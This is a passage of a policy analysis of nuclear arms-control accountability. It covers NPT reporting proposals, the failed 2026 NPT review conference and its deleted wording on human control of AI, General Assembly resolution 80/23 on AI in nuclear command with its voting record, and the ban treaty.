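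In its recommendations for the 2026 conference, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative proposed basing the reporting form on the five nuclear-weapon states' own framework and organizing it by the actions agreed in 2010, so that readers could compare all five states' answers on Action 5, for example. The Initiative asked for the number, type and status of warheads, the number and types of delivery vehicles, dismantled weapons, and the amount of fissile material made for weapons. But governments would supply this information "without prejudice to national security", which would let each one leave out whatever it considers sensitive.

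Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland also want fuller reports, but they put more emphasis on the meetings. Under their proposal, the chairs of the preparatory meetings would reserve time for the five nuclear-weapon states to present their progress on Article VI, jointly or individually. The chairs would then write a joint report recommending better ways to monitor Article VI, and the review conference would use it in a structured discussion. This would let states continue the discussion from year to year, so a question that a government avoided in the first year could come up again in the third.

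A standard reporting form and a discussion of the reports fit together fairly well, because together they would make governments address set topics and explain their figures. Most non-nuclear states want the discussion held in the committee on disarmament, where it would focus on whether the five nuclear-weapon states are disarming. Those five generally prefer the committee that handles peaceful uses and other issues, where the discussion would cover the whole treaty and include other states' reports. A government with an awkward record on warheads could then spend much of its time discussing nuclear energy.

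The general idea of transparency and accountability has broad support. Fifty-eight states backed a joint statement on it that Ireland delivered, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They are fewer than a third of the treaty's parties, but the Non-Aligned Movement also wants comparable figures and interactive discussion. The movement goes further by asking for disarmament deadlines, which all five nuclear-weapon states reject.

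### Where the five stand

All five nuclear-weapon states accept that they should report, and none has flatly refused to discuss its reports. Hartwell and Spilman compared what each state said at the 2024 and 2025 preparatory meetings.

Russia wants to keep the 2013 framework as it is. In 2025 it warned against attempts to "convert the NPT review process into a means of oversight and coercion". This description of accountability is hostile but partly accurate. Russia's 2026 report repeats that it does not believe in "universally applicable templates" for transparency.

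China also prefers the existing framework. It argues that a standard form would favour some nuclear-weapon states over others because their forces, policies and security differ. It also argues that the five should decide among themselves how often to report. It is more willing than Russia to discuss how others might review the reports, though not in the disarmament committee.

The United States supports presenting and discussing the reports, provided all five nuclear-weapon states take part, but rejects "benchmarks, targets, and timelines" for disarmament. Britain's position is similar. In 2024 it endorsed better, more consistent reports and an interactive discussion of them, but by 2025 it offered only to keep talking about whether to set aside formal time for one. It consults outsiders while drafting its report and has presented drafts at side events.

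France has gone furthest in supporting discussion of the reports, which it would make compulsory for the five nuclear-weapon states, voluntary for others, and open to campaigners and researchers. It has not endorsed a particular reporting form, and presents its own report as detailed enough to check against the 2010 plan. Its position is odd after its decision in early 2026 not to state the size of its arsenal, since it is also offering to answer questions about that arsenal.

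The positions on who must take part are harder to reconcile than those on the form. The United States will join only if Russia and China do. China says that if others review reports from the five nuclear-weapon states, they should also review reports from non-nuclear states under an ally's nuclear protection, and Russia makes much the same demand. The United States, Britain and France refuse. The United States sees the demand as an attempt to create a third category of state and to discredit its alliances.

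Russia and China have a reasonable point, since allies that host American bombs do have something to explain. The condition is also convenient for them, because they know the United States will not meet it. Hartwell and Spilman suggest encouraging every party to report, in whatever format suits it, without naming allies as a group. This voluntary approach would avoid the quarrel, but it would also let Germany or Belgium say nothing about the bombs on their soil.

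### The drafts of 2025

At the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference, the chair tried to turn these ideas into a decision. Under the chair's first paper, the five nuclear-weapon states would use a standard template for their reports, and non-nuclear states might develop their own, with room to cover nuclear sharing. All reports would be due three months before the conference. A subsidiary body of the disarmament committee would discuss them, and that body's chair could invite an independent organisation to open the discussion with an overview of the state of disarmament.

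The revised decision dropped the template, the passage on nuclear sharing, the subsidiary body and the independent overview. Reports would arrive "in due time", and the 2026 conference would only "consider further modalities" for discussing them. A separate list of recommendations restored the template, with "comparable and numerical information", but not the discussion of the reports. The meeting adopted neither text.

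The independent overview would have cost the five nuclear-weapon states very little money and revealed very little of what they keep secret. But delegates would have heard someone else describe the arsenals before the governments that own them spoke.

### The 2026 conference

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's UN ambassador and president of the 2026 conference, circulated a first draft of the final document unusually early, in the second week, to leave time for negotiation. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight over five versions, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

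The five disagreed openly about one another's arsenals but, according to Flatoff and Kimball, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. Hassan Elbahtimy, a scholar of nuclear politics who followed the conference in New York, compared two of the versions in *One Day To Go* (2026). The second revision mentioned keeping weapons at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and making agreements to exchange data and notify one another. In the third revision, of 21 May, the five had only to "explore voluntary measures". It also no longer included a request that the United States and Russia keep to the limits of New START.

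In the debate on an earlier version, France and Russia opposed wording that stressed urgency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The United States and Russia opposed a call for policies of no first use, and China opposed a call to extend arms control to all five nuclear-weapon states. The last draft dropped these passages or made them much vaguer. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) notes that the draft asked for "constructive dialogue on the basis of mutual respect" instead of negotiations on disarmament. Non-nuclear states won one dispute, when the United States tried to remove the draft's support for the treaty banning nuclear tests and most of the conference insisted on keeping it.

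By contrast, the third revision's text on reviewing national reports was quite strong. The parties would "decide" to hold structured, interactive discussions at review conferences, with one session for each of the five nuclear-weapon states. The UN's disarmament office would collect questions in advance and circulate them. This was close to UNIDIR's second option, and Elbahtimy called it the most concrete element in the draft.

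That wording lasted about a day. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the last draft, issued at midnight as 22 May began, dropped the word "interactive" and said the discussions would take place only in the next review cycle, in a "private plenary". This probably meant excluding campaigners, researchers and international organisations. Non-nuclear states could still have questioned the five nuclear-weapon states, but the public would not have heard the answers.

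Even this version had some value, since the five nuclear-weapon states were apparently prepared to accept it. The United States said it would have joined a consensus on the last draft, and Russia called the text a serious compromise. A single private round of questions may therefore be about the most that all five would concede in 2026.

A dispute about Iran then blocked the entire document. On the first day, the American delegation had objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. In the last draft, one paragraph was still in brackets, which marked it as unresolved. It said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused to be named and also objected that the conference president had dropped an earlier passage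 on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

Each government wanted the text to mention the other's conduct but not its own. Russia had taken a similar position in 2022 over Zaporizhzhia, and in 2026 a paragraph on North Korea was removed, apparently because Russia objected. A document that needs every party's agreement is poorly suited to recording what any of them has done wrong. This shields non-nuclear states such as Iran from criticism, as well as the five recognized nuclear powers.

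The president, Viet, could have put the draft forward anyway and made the objectors speak against it, but chose not to. Viet said afterwards that no state had blocked consensus because no consensus had existed. The decision was defensible for a neutral chair, but it spared every government from having to reject the text in public, which matters because damage to reputation is the main penalty available to other states. Elbahtimy adds that the draft had by then become so weak that few of the treaty's traditional supporters were sorry to lose it.

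In the final session, the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on the review process, including the discussion of national reports, as a separate decision. Hartwell and Spilman had recommended something similar a month earlier, since the parties had strengthened the review process that way in 1995. Japan supported the idea, but Russia rejected it, and China said that taking one part of the package was "not feasible", according to the United Nations. The president found no consensus on the proposal either. China had an arguable case, because governments had made concessions elsewhere in the draft in return for these paragraphs. Even so, Russia and China, two of the five states under review, stopped a review that the United States, also one of the five, was ready to accept.

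### The deleted passage on AI

The conference also did not adopt what could have been the first statement on human control of nuclear weapons agreed by all the NPT's parties. The first draft referred to maintaining human control and to reducing the risks of new technologies, including interference with command and control. Several states asked for more in the debate. The Arms Control Association reports that the next version, of 13 May, mentioned "in particular artificial intelligence". The second revision went further and called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control".

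All of this was gone from the third revision. All that remained was an item on the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of topics for discussion, and the last draft used the same phrase. Elbahtimy thinks the change eased the concerns of states reluctant to accept limits on military AI, but does not name those states. The United Nations' account does not name any objectors either.

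Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that Russia alone had opposed the passage in the earlier drafts and insisted on wording so hedged that it meant nothing. He says the passage was deleted in the last draft, but Elbahtimy's comparison shows that the words were already missing the day before.

The successive drafts help narrow down when the objection succeeded. The passage survived the open debate of 14 and 15 May and grew stronger in the second revision. Delegates began discussing that version in public on Monday 18 May, but by Tuesday some governments had asked for closed meetings, as Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) records. The public discussion had reached only paragraph 14, and the words on AI had been in paragraph 60 of the previous version. They were therefore removed during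 two or three days of private talks, and nobody outside the room can confirm who asked for the removal.

Russia is a plausible answer, since it objects to much of the vocabulary of human control. But if Rauf is right, Russia would not accept in a common text roughly what it had just promised in its own report. A government that puts such a promise in a common text gives up the freedom to reword it without the agreement of 190 other parties.

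### Who can block the rules

Because the parties customarily decide by consensus, any of them can block a new rule on reporting, including the five states whose reports it would cover. China, Russia and Iran did so in 2023, and China and Russia did so again on the last day of the 2026 conference. The conference's rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once all efforts at consensus have failed, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. Non-nuclear states could easily win such a vote, but they could not make a government that had voted against a discussion attend it. Some non-nuclear states also fear that a vote would permanently split the treaty's membership.

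The existing system has a standard in Article VI, though a loosely worded one, and it produces some information. But no party has to answer questions, no one checks the figures, and a government that publishes less than it did five years ago loses only some goodwill. France and Britain have both published less and remain members in good standing.

The five nuclear-weapon states could do more without any new rule. Nothing prevents Britain, France and the United States from taking public questions on their reports at the preparatory meeting in Vienna in 2028. Hartwell and Spilman warn that a process limited to those three would reward Russia and China for their secrecy, and the American condition that all five take part reflects the same fear. The concern has some merit, but requiring all five to take part also lets the least willing state hold back the rest.

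Further preparatory meetings follow in Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, and the next review conference is due in New York in 2031. A decision at that conference on questioning the five nuclear-weapon states would probably not take effect until the following review cycle, by which time governments will have replaced much of the software they use today.

The four nuclear powers outside the treaty submit no national reports, and even a perfect NPT review would not cover them. India or Pakistan could voluntarily report how it applies the principle of human control, but neither is likely to do so through a treaty it could join only by giving up its weapons.

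## General Assembly votes on AI in nuclear command

A single government can block a text at an NPT conference but not in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions can be put to a vote. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear powers voted for it, and it does not bind them.

### From committee draft to resolution

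All 193 UN members sit on the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security each autumn. One government or a small group writes a draft resolution, consults others and submits it. Any delegation can ask for a recorded vote on the whole draft or a single paragraph, so objections can be made public, unlike those made in the closed talks on the 2026 NPT document. Delegates may take five minutes to explain their votes. The committee then sends approved drafts to the full Assembly, where the same governments vote again, usually in the same way.

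In 2025 the First Committee approved 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Mexico began consulting other governments in July on its draft about nuclear command. The committee approved it on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it a month later as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9. Because abstentions do not count towards the result, the Assembly vote far exceeded any majority the rules could require.

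Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can set the UN's budget, but on peace and security it can only make recommendations to governments. The Security Council can impose obligations, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there. Non-nuclear states can therefore pass a resolution over the objections of these five only in the Assembly, where it would not be binding even if it used a strong verb such as "demands".

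### What the Assembly asked for

The resolution opens with nine paragraphs of preamble. In the first three, the UN General Assembly places AI within the case for disarmament by stating that only eliminating nuclear weapons guarantees that nobody will use them, and that reducing the risk is no substitute. It then notes that armed forces are adopting AI, and warns that AI could weaken human control, distort the information leaders rely on and shorten their time to respond. In the sixth paragraph it lists technical flaws, including malfunction, intrusion, bias and "hallucinations" (false outputs presented as fact). In the ninth it suggests that AI could help to verify disarmament.

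The preamble also cites promises that nuclear powers have already made, including the American-Chinese affirmation of 2024 and the commitment to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The Assembly attributes the latter only to France and Britain, perhaps through a drafting error, although the United States made that commitment jointly with them.

The requests are in four numbered paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The Assembly names no country, so the demand applies to all nine nuclear powers and any future one. It covers whole systems, including the warning stage, not just the final decision. It also covers systems without AI, including older automation such as the Soviet Dead Hand.

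The Assembly does not define "control" or "oversight". Oversight could mean an officer who watches a program, an inspector who audits the officer's unit, or a parliament that questions the defence minister. It could also mean supervision by other states, but that is the least likely reading because the resolution gives other states no role in a command system. Mennesson and Harjani list the meaning of both words among the questions governments still have to settle.

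The second paragraph is narrower and urges "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to publish policies on human control. In the NPT, that term covers only five states, which would leave out the other four nuclear powers. But the resolution is not an NPT document and does not define the term. India and North Korea would also have trouble using the NPT definition to exempt themselves. The day before the committee voted, India's delegate called India a responsible nuclear weapon state, and North Korea's said that the country's constitution fixes its status as one, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

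The words "have not yet done so" allow each of the five to argue that something it has already published is enough. But the Assembly asks for more than a promise, since "operationalizing" human control suggests procedures that officers must follow. A policy should also state that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", though it is unclear what counts as initiating a decision. If a program reports an attack and a president then has three minutes to respond, one could argue that the program initiated the decision even though a person made it.

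The same paragraph asks these states to "voluntarily inform relevant forums" about their measures, "without prejudice to national security". A government can therefore decline to report, or report very little on the grounds that the details are secret. The twelve states that proposed a standard NPT reporting form accepted the same security exception. Without this exception, the nuclear powers would probably have rejected the request outright, though most of them rejected the resolution even with it.

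In the third paragraph, the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in existing disarmament bodies. The main ones are the NPT meetings and the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum of 65 states in Geneva. Both work by consensus, so the nuclear powers that lost the Assembly vote could block the follow-up in either one.

The resolution's fourth paragraph puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session. The Assembly did not ask for a report, an expert group or a meeting, which left the resolution with little follow-up. Mexico told the committee that its draft would cost nothing and create no new mechanism. That removed one possible objection at a time when the UN was short of money. The United States and Russia both cited costs when they opposed a group of experts on verifying disarmament.

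### How the nuclear powers and their allies voted

The committee voted separately on the preamble's list of technical flaws and on returning to the subject the next year. The roll calls are in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

| State | Technical flaws of AI | Return to the subject next year | Whole draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, France, United Kingdom, Israel | Against | Against | Against |
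| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |
| Australia | In favour | In favour | In favour |
| Japan, Canada, Belgium | Abstained | In favour | Abstained |
| South Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| The other 27 NATO members without their own nuclear weapons | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
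| Belarus | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

In the full Assembly, the same six nuclear powers voted against the resolution and the other three abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the remaining votes against.

The votes of non-nuclear states closely followed their alliances. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained in committee, as did Japan, South Korea and Belarus, which hosts Russian weapons, making up 32 of the 44 abstentions. Within the European Union, France voted against, the 22 other NATO members abstained, and the four states outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted in favour. Among the states usually counted as protected by American nuclear weapons, only Australia supported the draft.

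The votes on individual paragraphs show differences between states that don't appear in the totals. Japan, Canada and Belgium did not endorse the draft but wanted the Assembly to return to the subject. Belgium's vote is notable because the country hosts American nuclear bombs. Pakistan was the only nuclear power to vote for any of the paragraphs that the committee considered separately.

### The reasons they gave

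The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, as Mennesson and Harjani report. The objection is accurate in that the preamble mentions possible benefits only for disarmament and not, for example, for recognising a false alarm. But other governments made much the same criticism and voted differently. Australia, which wanted more balance, and Switzerland, which would have liked more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, both voted in favour. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities, though its delegate praised Mexico's efforts, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

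A lack of balance therefore cannot fully explain the three votes against. France and Britain rejected a resolution that quotes their own promise, and both opposed putting the subject on the next agenda. They may have objected more to the Assembly supervising the subject than to the wording. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian research institute, suggests that the major nuclear powers opposed the resolution to avoid future commitments that could constrain them. It is reasonable for a government to worry about being constrained by commitments that its rivals might ignore.

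Russia gave the fullest explanation of its vote. Its delegate argued that governments should not separate AI in nuclear command from wider questions of strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such talks because of the subject's sensitivity. The delegate also called the draft premature because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. The objection about definitions is partly reasonable, since the resolution leaves much undefined. But governments could have used the Assembly to work on definitions, and Russia voted against discussing the subject there again. Talks held mainly among nuclear-armed states would also give the smallest role to the states asking them to account for nuclear risk.

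China abstained, but Mennesson and Harjani describe its reasoning as similar to that of the nuclear powers that voted against. Pakistan complained that the text did not address nuclear risks from AI outside command systems. It also complained that the text did not account for differences in how nuclear powers manage these systems and how much they disclose. The second complaint has some merit, because a small arsenal may well need more secrecy than a large one.

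ORF considers India's position in light of its nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. In October 2025 India told the First Committee that human judgment and oversight were essential in military AI. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but argues that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" while other countries' positions change. On that view, abstaining let India support the principle without limiting its future choices.

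Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about technical flaws. It said that malfunction and intrusion affect all digital systems, not just AI, and that the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The distinction between AI and other digital systems is useful, since an ordinary computer chip caused the American false alarms of 1980. Still, the first numbered paragraph covers all command systems, so the resolution does not depend on which failures are specific to AI.

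Mexico could not answer these criticisms when delegates explained their votes, because the Assembly's rules bar sponsors from explaining votes on their own drafts. Its delegate had argued for the draft beforehand, telling the committee that "this is your text" because it included other governments' proposals, and warning that failing to address the risks could end in catastrophe.

The closest thing to a reply came from other governments that voted in favour. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which did not support it anyway. Zimbabwe (2025) said its vote did not authorise any use of nuclear weapons. This addressed the familiar worry that demanding human control might seem to legitimise a human decision to launch. Mexico's draft also addresses this worry by repeating that its demands apply "pending the total elimination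 of nuclear weapons".

### Why the text on military AI in general won more votes

The Assembly had first taken up military AI a year earlier, in December 2024, when it adopted resolution 79/239, introduced by the Netherlands and South Korea. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage in the life of an AI system. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report on opportunities and challenges, with the views of governments attached. Pakistan, which is outside the NPT, stated its support for "meaningful human control" over nuclear use in a 2025 reply to a UN request for views, apparently the one made under this resolution.

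The follow-up, resolution 80/58, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, on the same day as the nuclear text. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. France, Britain, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, although none of them had supported the nuclear text. The Assembly arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 and asked the UN's disarmament office for a summary.

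The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. It explained its change of position by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). This objection was to resolution 80/58, not the nuclear text. Three days of informal talks fall far short of centralised control, but the American concern was about where such talks might lead. Klare connects the objection to President Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI.

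Several differences between the texts probably explain why 44 states abstained on the nuclear text and only 5 on resolution 80/58. In resolution 80/58 the Assembly encouraged governments to discuss both the benefits and the risks of AI. In the nuclear text it made a demand about particular weapons systems and tied that demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons. A NATO government can easily support talks on military AI, but would find it harder to support a demand directed at the United States, Britain and France, because the alliance relies on their weapons.

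The voting record supports the explanation based on alliances. Of the 44 abstentions, 32 came from allied states, three from nuclear powers, and only nine from other states. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the Assembly's work on military AI, both abstained on the nuclear text. They are unlikely to consider AI in missile warning less dangerous than AI in logistics.

An abstention was still milder than the allies' usual response to nuclear resolutions they dislike. On the same day, the Assembly voted 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions, to adopt a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The AI resolution received almost the same number of votes in favour but only 9 against. Japan, for example, voted against the ban-treaty draft in committee and abstained on AI. Mexico avoided the allies' opposition without winning their support, but a few of them might vote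 in favour if a future text said more about AI's benefits.

### The 2026 session and a separate UN initiative

The subject was due to return to the First Committee in autumn 2026, during the Assembly's eighty-first session. It is unclear whether the committee voted on a new nuclear text. An agenda item allows governments to submit a draft but does not require them to.

UN resolutions on AI do not always win large majorities. That November, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft concerned the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI, so the result is a poor guide to how governments would vote on AI in nuclear command.

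The military AI initiative that the UN announced in October 2026 came from its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, not from the General Assembly. That summer UNIDIR had opened a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five nuclear-weapon states (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). Under the October plans, the centre would host a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, draw up voluntary guidelines for companies, and study how armed groups misuse AI.

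UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, warned that the margin for human judgment was narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain". Geiss said it was hard to tell when people would lose control as AI spread into early warning and other tasks, but was vague about what the forum would do. Nothing in the announcement would require a nuclear power to report on its command systems.

The five were willing to fund this work although none of them had voted for resolution 80/23. Research and voluntary discussion commit them to very little. The work with companies could matter for nuclear command, since a contractor that followed good testing rules for its military software might also apply them to a warning system. Other states could not check whether it had, because the guidelines are voluntary and the contracts would probably be secret.

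### What a majority vote can do

Non-nuclear states used resolution 80/23 to set a standard for all nine nuclear powers, which the NPT cannot do. None of the nine voted for it, though seven have made promises that overlap with it. Diplomats can now ask Britain how it is meeting a standard that 118 states endorsed, but Britain can answer that it voted against the resolution.

The vote also made positions public. Outsiders cannot confirm who had the words on human control removed from the 2026 NPT draft, but anyone can look up who opposed them in the Assembly. Several governments gave reasons that others can now test. If the United States, Britain and France object that the text ignores AI's benefits for nuclear command, other states can ask them to describe those benefits and the evidence for them. But the Assembly's procedure does not include questions, and nobody can require an answer. Delegates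 may speak for up to five minutes, but they do not have to speak at all.

Statements made since the vote are a rough test of whether the resolution changed policy. India, which had been silent on human control, addressed it two months later at the Conference on Disarmament, the kind of forum the Assembly had in mind. Russia made its firmer promise in the spring, a few months after calling the Assembly's effort premature. The resolution may have influenced both countries, but the timing does not prove it. Russia's report was due before the NPT conference anyway, and India may have followed other nuclear powers that had already made such promises. France only referred to its earlier promise, and the United States loosened its wording. None of these statements sets out procedures, so the public record shows almost no progress on the Assembly's request to put human control into practice.

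A resolution can also supply the wording for a later treaty. In 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish proposal for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Seven years later governments signed the NPT, which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. In 2016 a majority voted to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons without the support of most nuclear powers, and none of the nine has joined the resulting treaty. The vote on resolution 80/23 looks more like the 2016 vote. But most nuclear powers say they agree that people should control nuclear weapons, while most reject the ban. Negotiators could start from wording that some nuclear powers already accept, such as the French and British promise in the preamble, and try to get the others to sign it.

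## The ban treaty and nuclear-weapon-free zones

The General Assembly's 2016 vote led to negotiations that produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) in July 2017. All nine nuclear powers boycotted the negotiations. By 2017, non-nuclear states had spent half a century writing regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, Africa and other areas. Unlike General Assembly resolutions, the TPNW and the regional treaties are legally binding, but only on the governments that join them.

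### What the ban treaty requires

Article 1 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' 2026 briefing book, says a party may not develop, test, make, possess or use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on its territory. A party also may not threaten to use them, which rules out deterrence. It may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do these things, so it could hardly ask the United States for nuclear protection. The treaty allows no reservations. A party must give twelve months' notice to leave, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends.

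A nuclear power can disarm first and then join, or join first and then disarm. If France joined with its weapons still in service, it would have to take these steps:

1. Within 30 days, declare to the UN Secretary-General that it has nuclear weapons.
2. Take them off operational status immediately.
3. Within 60 days, submit a binding plan, with deadlines, for destroying the weapons and closing or converting the factories.
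4. Negotiate the plan with an international authority chosen by the parties, and put it to their next meeting for approval.
5. Destroy the weapons within ten years, a limit the parties set in 2022, and report progress to every meeting until it has finished.
6. Negotiate an agreement with the IAEA to confirm that no nuclear material is going into weapons.

Belgium, which hosts American bombs, would have 90 days to get them removed.

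On paper, this is a more complete form of accountability than anything in the NPT. A nuclear power would have to meet a clear standard, admit inspectors, report regularly and submit its plan to other parties, who could reject it. The second step, standing down its weapons at once, is the hardest to accept. France, for example, would have to do this even if Russia kept every missile on alert. Rivals could agree to join on the same day, and the parties may add protocols on disarmament, but no article makes one country's disarmament depend on another's.

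The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) does not bind any nuclear power, because none has joined it and a treaty creates duties only for states that consent to it. A rule can also become binding through custom, if states generally follow it and regard it as law. The five nuclear-weapon states said in 2018 that they would not accept any claim that the TPNW contributes to such a custom. A custom against nuclear weapons would be hard to show while nine governments keep them and many others rely on them.

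The ban treaty has no rules on AI or command systems. A disarmed country would not need any, but without them the treaty sets no standard for the years before disarmament.

### The nuclear powers' objections

The United States, Britain and France said on the day the ban treaty was adopted that it disregarded the realities of international security and that they did not intend to ever join it. In their 2018 statement, the five nuclear-weapon states said the treaty contradicted the NPT and risked undermining it.

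The more serious objection concerns security. The treaty makes nuclear weapons unlawful for its parties, but it does not set out how a government that feels threatened by a nuclear-armed neighbour could deter that neighbour without them. The parties reply that the weapons themselves are the danger. Their 2026 declaration calls them "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the 2026 conference, said the idea that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them "defies credibility", as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports.

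This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deterrence can last indefinitely, but it offers little to Poland, which has to worry about Russia this year. South Africa's own example is of limited help because the country gave up its bombs as the Cold War was ending and had no nuclear-armed neighbour.

The charge that the ban treaty weakens the NPT rests partly on two articles. Article 3 requires non-nuclear parties to keep their existing IAEA safeguards, or to accept the standard agreement if they have none. Critics wanted the article to require the stricter Additional Protocol, but the NPT does not require that either. Article 18 preserves a party's duties under other treaties only where they are "consistent with the Treaty", which critics read as placing the ban above the NPT. A conflict is hard to find in practice, since the NPT does not require a non-nuclear state to do anything the ban forbids.

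Critics also blame the ban for dividing the NPT's members. The ban's parties answer that Article VI requires all NPT members to pursue disarmament measures, and that a ban is one. The record of failed NPT conferences mostly supports them. The 2015 conference collapsed before the ban existed, the 2022 conference broke down over Ukraine, and the 2026 one broke down over Iran. The ban may have added to the ill feeling, but it did not cause those failures.

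### Whether stigma changes anything

Supporters of the ban treaty never expected the nuclear powers to sign it soon. They think a ban works indirectly, by making nuclear weapons disreputable. Banks and pension funds would stop financing the companies that build them, and voters in allied countries would object to hosting the weapons. Nuclear powers would then find their arsenals more expensive and harder to defend politically.

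Bans on other weapons offer some evidence that stigma can have an effect in countries that have not joined a treaty. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said it would stop making them, although the United States had never joined the treaty against them. But the United States still sent old cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. If states that had accepted a ban gave it up under threat, stigma is unlikely to persuade governments that never accepted one and consider their weapons essential.

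The evidence that the ban has put financial pressure on nuclear-weapon companies is mixed. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and a Dutch partner group counted about 340 financial institutions with large investments in these companies in 2021, and about 260 in early 2025. The ban may have contributed to this fall, but some investors acted long before it, such as Norway's state pension fund, which began excluding such companies in the mid-2000s. Losing investors also does limited damage to a company whose main customer is a government that will pay what the weapons cost.

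The nuclear powers spent 118.8 billion dollars on their arsenals in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, according to ICAN figures that Karim reports. Much of this money went to programmes that governments approved years ago, so the increase doesn't prove that stigma has had no effect. But any effect has been too small to stop spending from rising.

Many non-nuclear states support the ban treaty, but they have been slow to join it. In Asia, 33 of 45 states are parties, signatories or other supporters, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). Worldwide, states have joined more slowly than they joined the NPT or the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Its membership fell behind theirs about three and a half years after it opened for signature. In December 2025, 119 states voted for the General Assembly's resolution supporting the treaty,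 but a year later only 75 were parties.

Allies of nuclear powers are the most important test of whether stigma works, because they can refuse to host weapons or take part in nuclear planning. Four NATO members observed the ban treaty's first meeting in 2022, three observed in 2023, and none did in 2025. Japan stayed away from the 2026 conference, although survivors of Hiroshima had asked it to attend. Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese campaigner, reports in the newsletter *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* that Australia planned to send the deputy speaker of its lower house as an observer. Kawasaki also describes a debate in Japan about loosening the country's long-standing policy of not allowing nuclear weapons in, in anticipation of a new American cruise missile. If stigma were working as the theory predicts, Japan would be one of the first places to show it, but the debate there is moving in the opposite direction.

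Supporters can reply that a norm takes decades to form, as the norm against chemical weapons did. That may be true, but the theory would be easier to test if they said what changes they expect and by when.

### The first review conference

The parties met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review the treaty's first five years. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026), an Associated Press story, is the fullest news account. Besides the 75 parties, 26 states that had signed but not ratified the treaty and 46 observers took part. All nine nuclear powers boycotted the meeting. The treaty requires the organisers to invite non-parties as observers, so the nine could have come and explained themselves without accepting any of its obligations, and would only have had to pay a share of the costs.

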